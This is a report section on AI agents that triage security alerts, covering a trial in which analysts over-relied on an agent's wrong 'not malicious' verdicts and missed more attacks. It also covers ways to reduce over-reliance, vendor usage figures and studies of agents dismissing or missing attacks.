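Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict from the agent missed the attack 2.7 times as often as analysts working without the agent. Each analyst saw only one such email, and about 26 of 56 missed it with the agent, compared with about 9 of 52 without. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the emails may explain part of it. The group with the agent saw the emails marked malicious first and may have expected the rest to be harmless, while the other group saw the emails in random order.

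The agent also prevented many false alarms. Of the 19 harmless emails that the agent judged correctly, an average analyst wrongly flagged about seven without its help and three with it. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, its verdict made no clear difference, and both groups got about half of those emails wrong.

Bono estimates that analysts who read only the emails marked malicious would find 3.1 to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. The higher figure assumes an agent that makes no mistakes, and the lower one assumes more malicious emails and an agent with 80 per cent precision and recall. About 83 per cent of the gain comes from skipping the other emails, and Bono concludes that reading them has little benefit.

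Analysts save a great deal of time by skipping the emails the agent marks "not malicious", but the trial's own figures suggest they would miss roughly one attack in nine as a result. If the agent flags 80 of 100 malicious emails and analysts confirm 88 per cent of those, they catch 70. If they also read the other 20, they would catch 54 per cent of them, or about 11 more. Microsoft also sells the agent, so an independent repeat of the trial would be valuable.

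Research on other kinds of automation suggests ways to reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises studies in which people relied less on a recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer at the shop could therefore read the upload request, the call to `badge.php` and the script itself, then write down a verdict before seeing the agent's.

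How well this would work for log analysis is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that over-reliance appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) finds few experiments on how trust signals, such as confidence scores, affect security analysts' decisions. A team can measure how often its own reviewers accept a wrong verdict by occasionally giving them a known attack labelled "harmless".

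### Use in security teams

Most figures on everyday use come from companies that sell these products. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 39 per cent of respondents used AI in full production. *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Triage Agent handles about 80 per cent of alerts in the company's security product, Defender. Neither figure measures how many verdicts were right. The field check of SherAgent did measure this, but people reviewed fewer than 2 per cent of its live alerts.

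The Dropzone survey also found that 55 per cent of alerts are never investigated. An agent that misses some attacks could therefore improve security if it handles alerts that nobody would otherwise read, but it could make security worse if its verdicts replace careful review.

An agent can miss an attack because a search returns nothing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested agents on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. With five existing approaches, the agent got at least one empty result in 97 to 208 of the attack investigations, depending on the approach. With AIDA, the study's own method, this happened in ten, and the agent always retrieved at least one record before deciding on an attack alert. AIDA passed on to analysts 23 of the 26 attacks that all five other approaches had missed.

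Limits on what a model may dismiss can also help. In Canale's simulation, Gemini 4 alone cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day but dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks detected. A more complete system sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model dismiss others only when it was very confident. In that system, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, losing none of the 127 attacks detected in three simulated periods and 4 of the 128 detected in three others.

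The second system also had better detection before the model ran, so the limits do not explain all of the improvement. Conditions in the simulation also helped, because every log was available and nearly all accounts and machines had correct identifiers. The complete system found only 17 per cent of attacks of the types that Canale had excluded from tuning.
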